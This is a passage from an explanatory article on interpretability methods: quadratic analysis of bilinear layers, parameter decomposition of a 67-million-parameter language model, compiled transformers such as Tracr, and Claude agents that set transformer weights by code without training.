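
(R − L)² = R² − 2RL + L²

The coefficients 1, −2 and 1 describe the whole computation. Texture on either side excites the neuron, and equal texture on both sides cancels. Gromov's squaring neurons are also of this type, with w equal to v.

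For a whole layer, one can add up the coefficients of all the neurons that affect a chosen output and put them in a symmetric matrix Q, so that the output is xᵀQx. The eigenvectors q of this matrix and their eigenvalues λ give

output = λ₁(q₁ · x)² + λ₂(q₂ · x)² + …

If only a few eigenvalues are large, a few directions account for most of the layer's contribution to that output. According to Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, researchers have used this kind of analysis to extract circuits for specific behaviours from weight matrices.

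The method has limits. With 768 inputs, Q has 295,296 distinct entries for each output. Its axes mean nothing if they are arbitrary directions in a residual stream, so a reader still has to compare the eigenvectors with vectors of known meaning. A transformer with bilinear layers also still has attention and normalisation, which make a weight's effect depend on context.

### Splitting trained weights into parts

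Parameter decomposition leaves the trained model as it is and looks for a better way to divide up its weights. The rotated two-input network shows the idea. Its first matrix had the entries 1.2, −0.8, 1.6 and 0.6, which reveal little individually. But the matrix is the sum of two simple parts:

| | From input 1 | From input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To hidden unit 1 | 1.2 + 0 | 0 − 0.8 |
| To hidden unit 2 | 1.6 + 0 | 0 + 0.6 |

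One part reads only input 1 and writes along the direction (0.6, 0.8), while the other reads only input 2 and writes along (−0.8, 0.6). When input 2 is zero, removing the second part does not change the output. Each part is a rank-one matrix because it reads one direction and writes one direction.

In a real network nobody knows the parts in advance, so a training procedure searches for them. The parts must add up to the original weights, and each prediction should need as few of them as possible. A second network estimates which parts each position in the text needs. Removing any combination of the other parts should then leave the model's output nearly unchanged. This condition rules out the cancellations that made the results of Drori's pruning misleading. If two parts cancel, removing both may be harmless, but removing only one isn't, so both count as needed.

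*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) presented early versions of the method, which recovered known mechanisms in toy models. Text adds a difficulty because a word's importance can depend on its context. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) gives the example "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". A network that scored each word separately might give both occurrences of "bank" the same importance, although the second matters more for predicting what follows "manager".

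Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Their training used both random removals and adversarial ones, which a search selects to do as much damage as possible. They split 24 of the model's matrices, excluding the embeddings, into about 10,000 parts that were in use. The model typically needs 205 of these at a given position in the text. Many have a recognisable role, such as one in an attention layer that responds to the word "it". When the researchers repeated the training with the limit on the number of parts set anywhere from half to four times its original value, the number in use stayed about the same, which suggests that the parts reflect the model more than the chosen settings.

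Bushnaq and colleagues used one part to edit the model by hand. This part read a direction that was active on the first character of emoticons, such as a colon, and they pointed its output direction towards the letter "o". They knew from reading the part what this edit would do. The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. However, an adapter trained on 947 examples did the same job with fewer side effects, and the researchers had chosen the task because it looked easy.

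The decomposition is far from exact. The original model has a loss of 2.71, but with only the needed parts switched on, the loss rises to between 2.94 and 3.02, about what the model had reached after a tenth of its training. An adversary that removes supposedly unneeded parts does moderate damage with 20 search steps and ruins the predictions with 320.

Bushnaq and colleagues found a circuit of only 14 parts that correctly closed the bracket in "< u , v >", but it failed completely when an adversary could restore other parts. The circuit that withstood the adversary was much more intricate. Both circuits show how strongly one part influences another, but not the function that connects them, so neither fully explains the computation.

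### Writing weights in code

If a person or program sets the weights deliberately, their meaning is known from the start, as in the hand-written network of curve detectors. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner, Kramár and colleagues described in 2023, turns programs written in a small language called RASP into transformer weights that carry them out. Compiled models are useful for checking other methods because the correct circuit is known. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues used them in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* to test a program that searches for circuits.

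Language models can now write a transformer's weights. Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, gave Claude agents an empty transformer and banned any form of training. An agent wrote code to set the weights, checked the model's accuracy, and revised the code, usually for about 40 rounds. A separate agent checked the work for rule-breaking and for changes that a person could not understand.

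On 13 tasks with known algorithms, such as sorting and multiplication, every run with Claude Opus 5.5 reached 100% accuracy on 2,000 new examples. The smallest perfect models had a median of 166 parameters. The one for greatest common divisors repeats a single step 1,000 times, replacing the numbers A and B with |A − B| and the smaller of the two. Starting from 12 and 8, this gives (4, 8), (4, 4), (0, 4) and then (4, 0), where it stays, so the answer is 4. Each step takes three ReLU neurons, which is enough because

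|A − B| = ReLU(A − B) + ReLU(B − A)

min(A, B) = ReLU(A) − ReLU(A − B)

when neither number is negative. The tests used numbers of up to three digits, and larger ones might need more than 1,000 steps.

To check that the models were understandable, Mehta and colleagues had Claude describe each one in at most 200 words, then rebuild it from the description in a new session. The rebuilt models for the 13 tasks were all perfectly accurate, but this is weak evidence because Claude already knows how to sort numbers. The size of the rebuilt models is better evidence. They had on average 1.7 times as many parameters as the originals, while models built without the description had about 2,000 times as many.

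Results were weaker where nobody knows a complete algorithm. The best model for judging whether a film review is positive matches 1,515 hand-written word patterns and reverses the sentiment of positive words that follow a negation. This model and those for two other language tasks did much better than always giving the most common answer. On a fourth task, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, the hand-written models did worse than that baseline.
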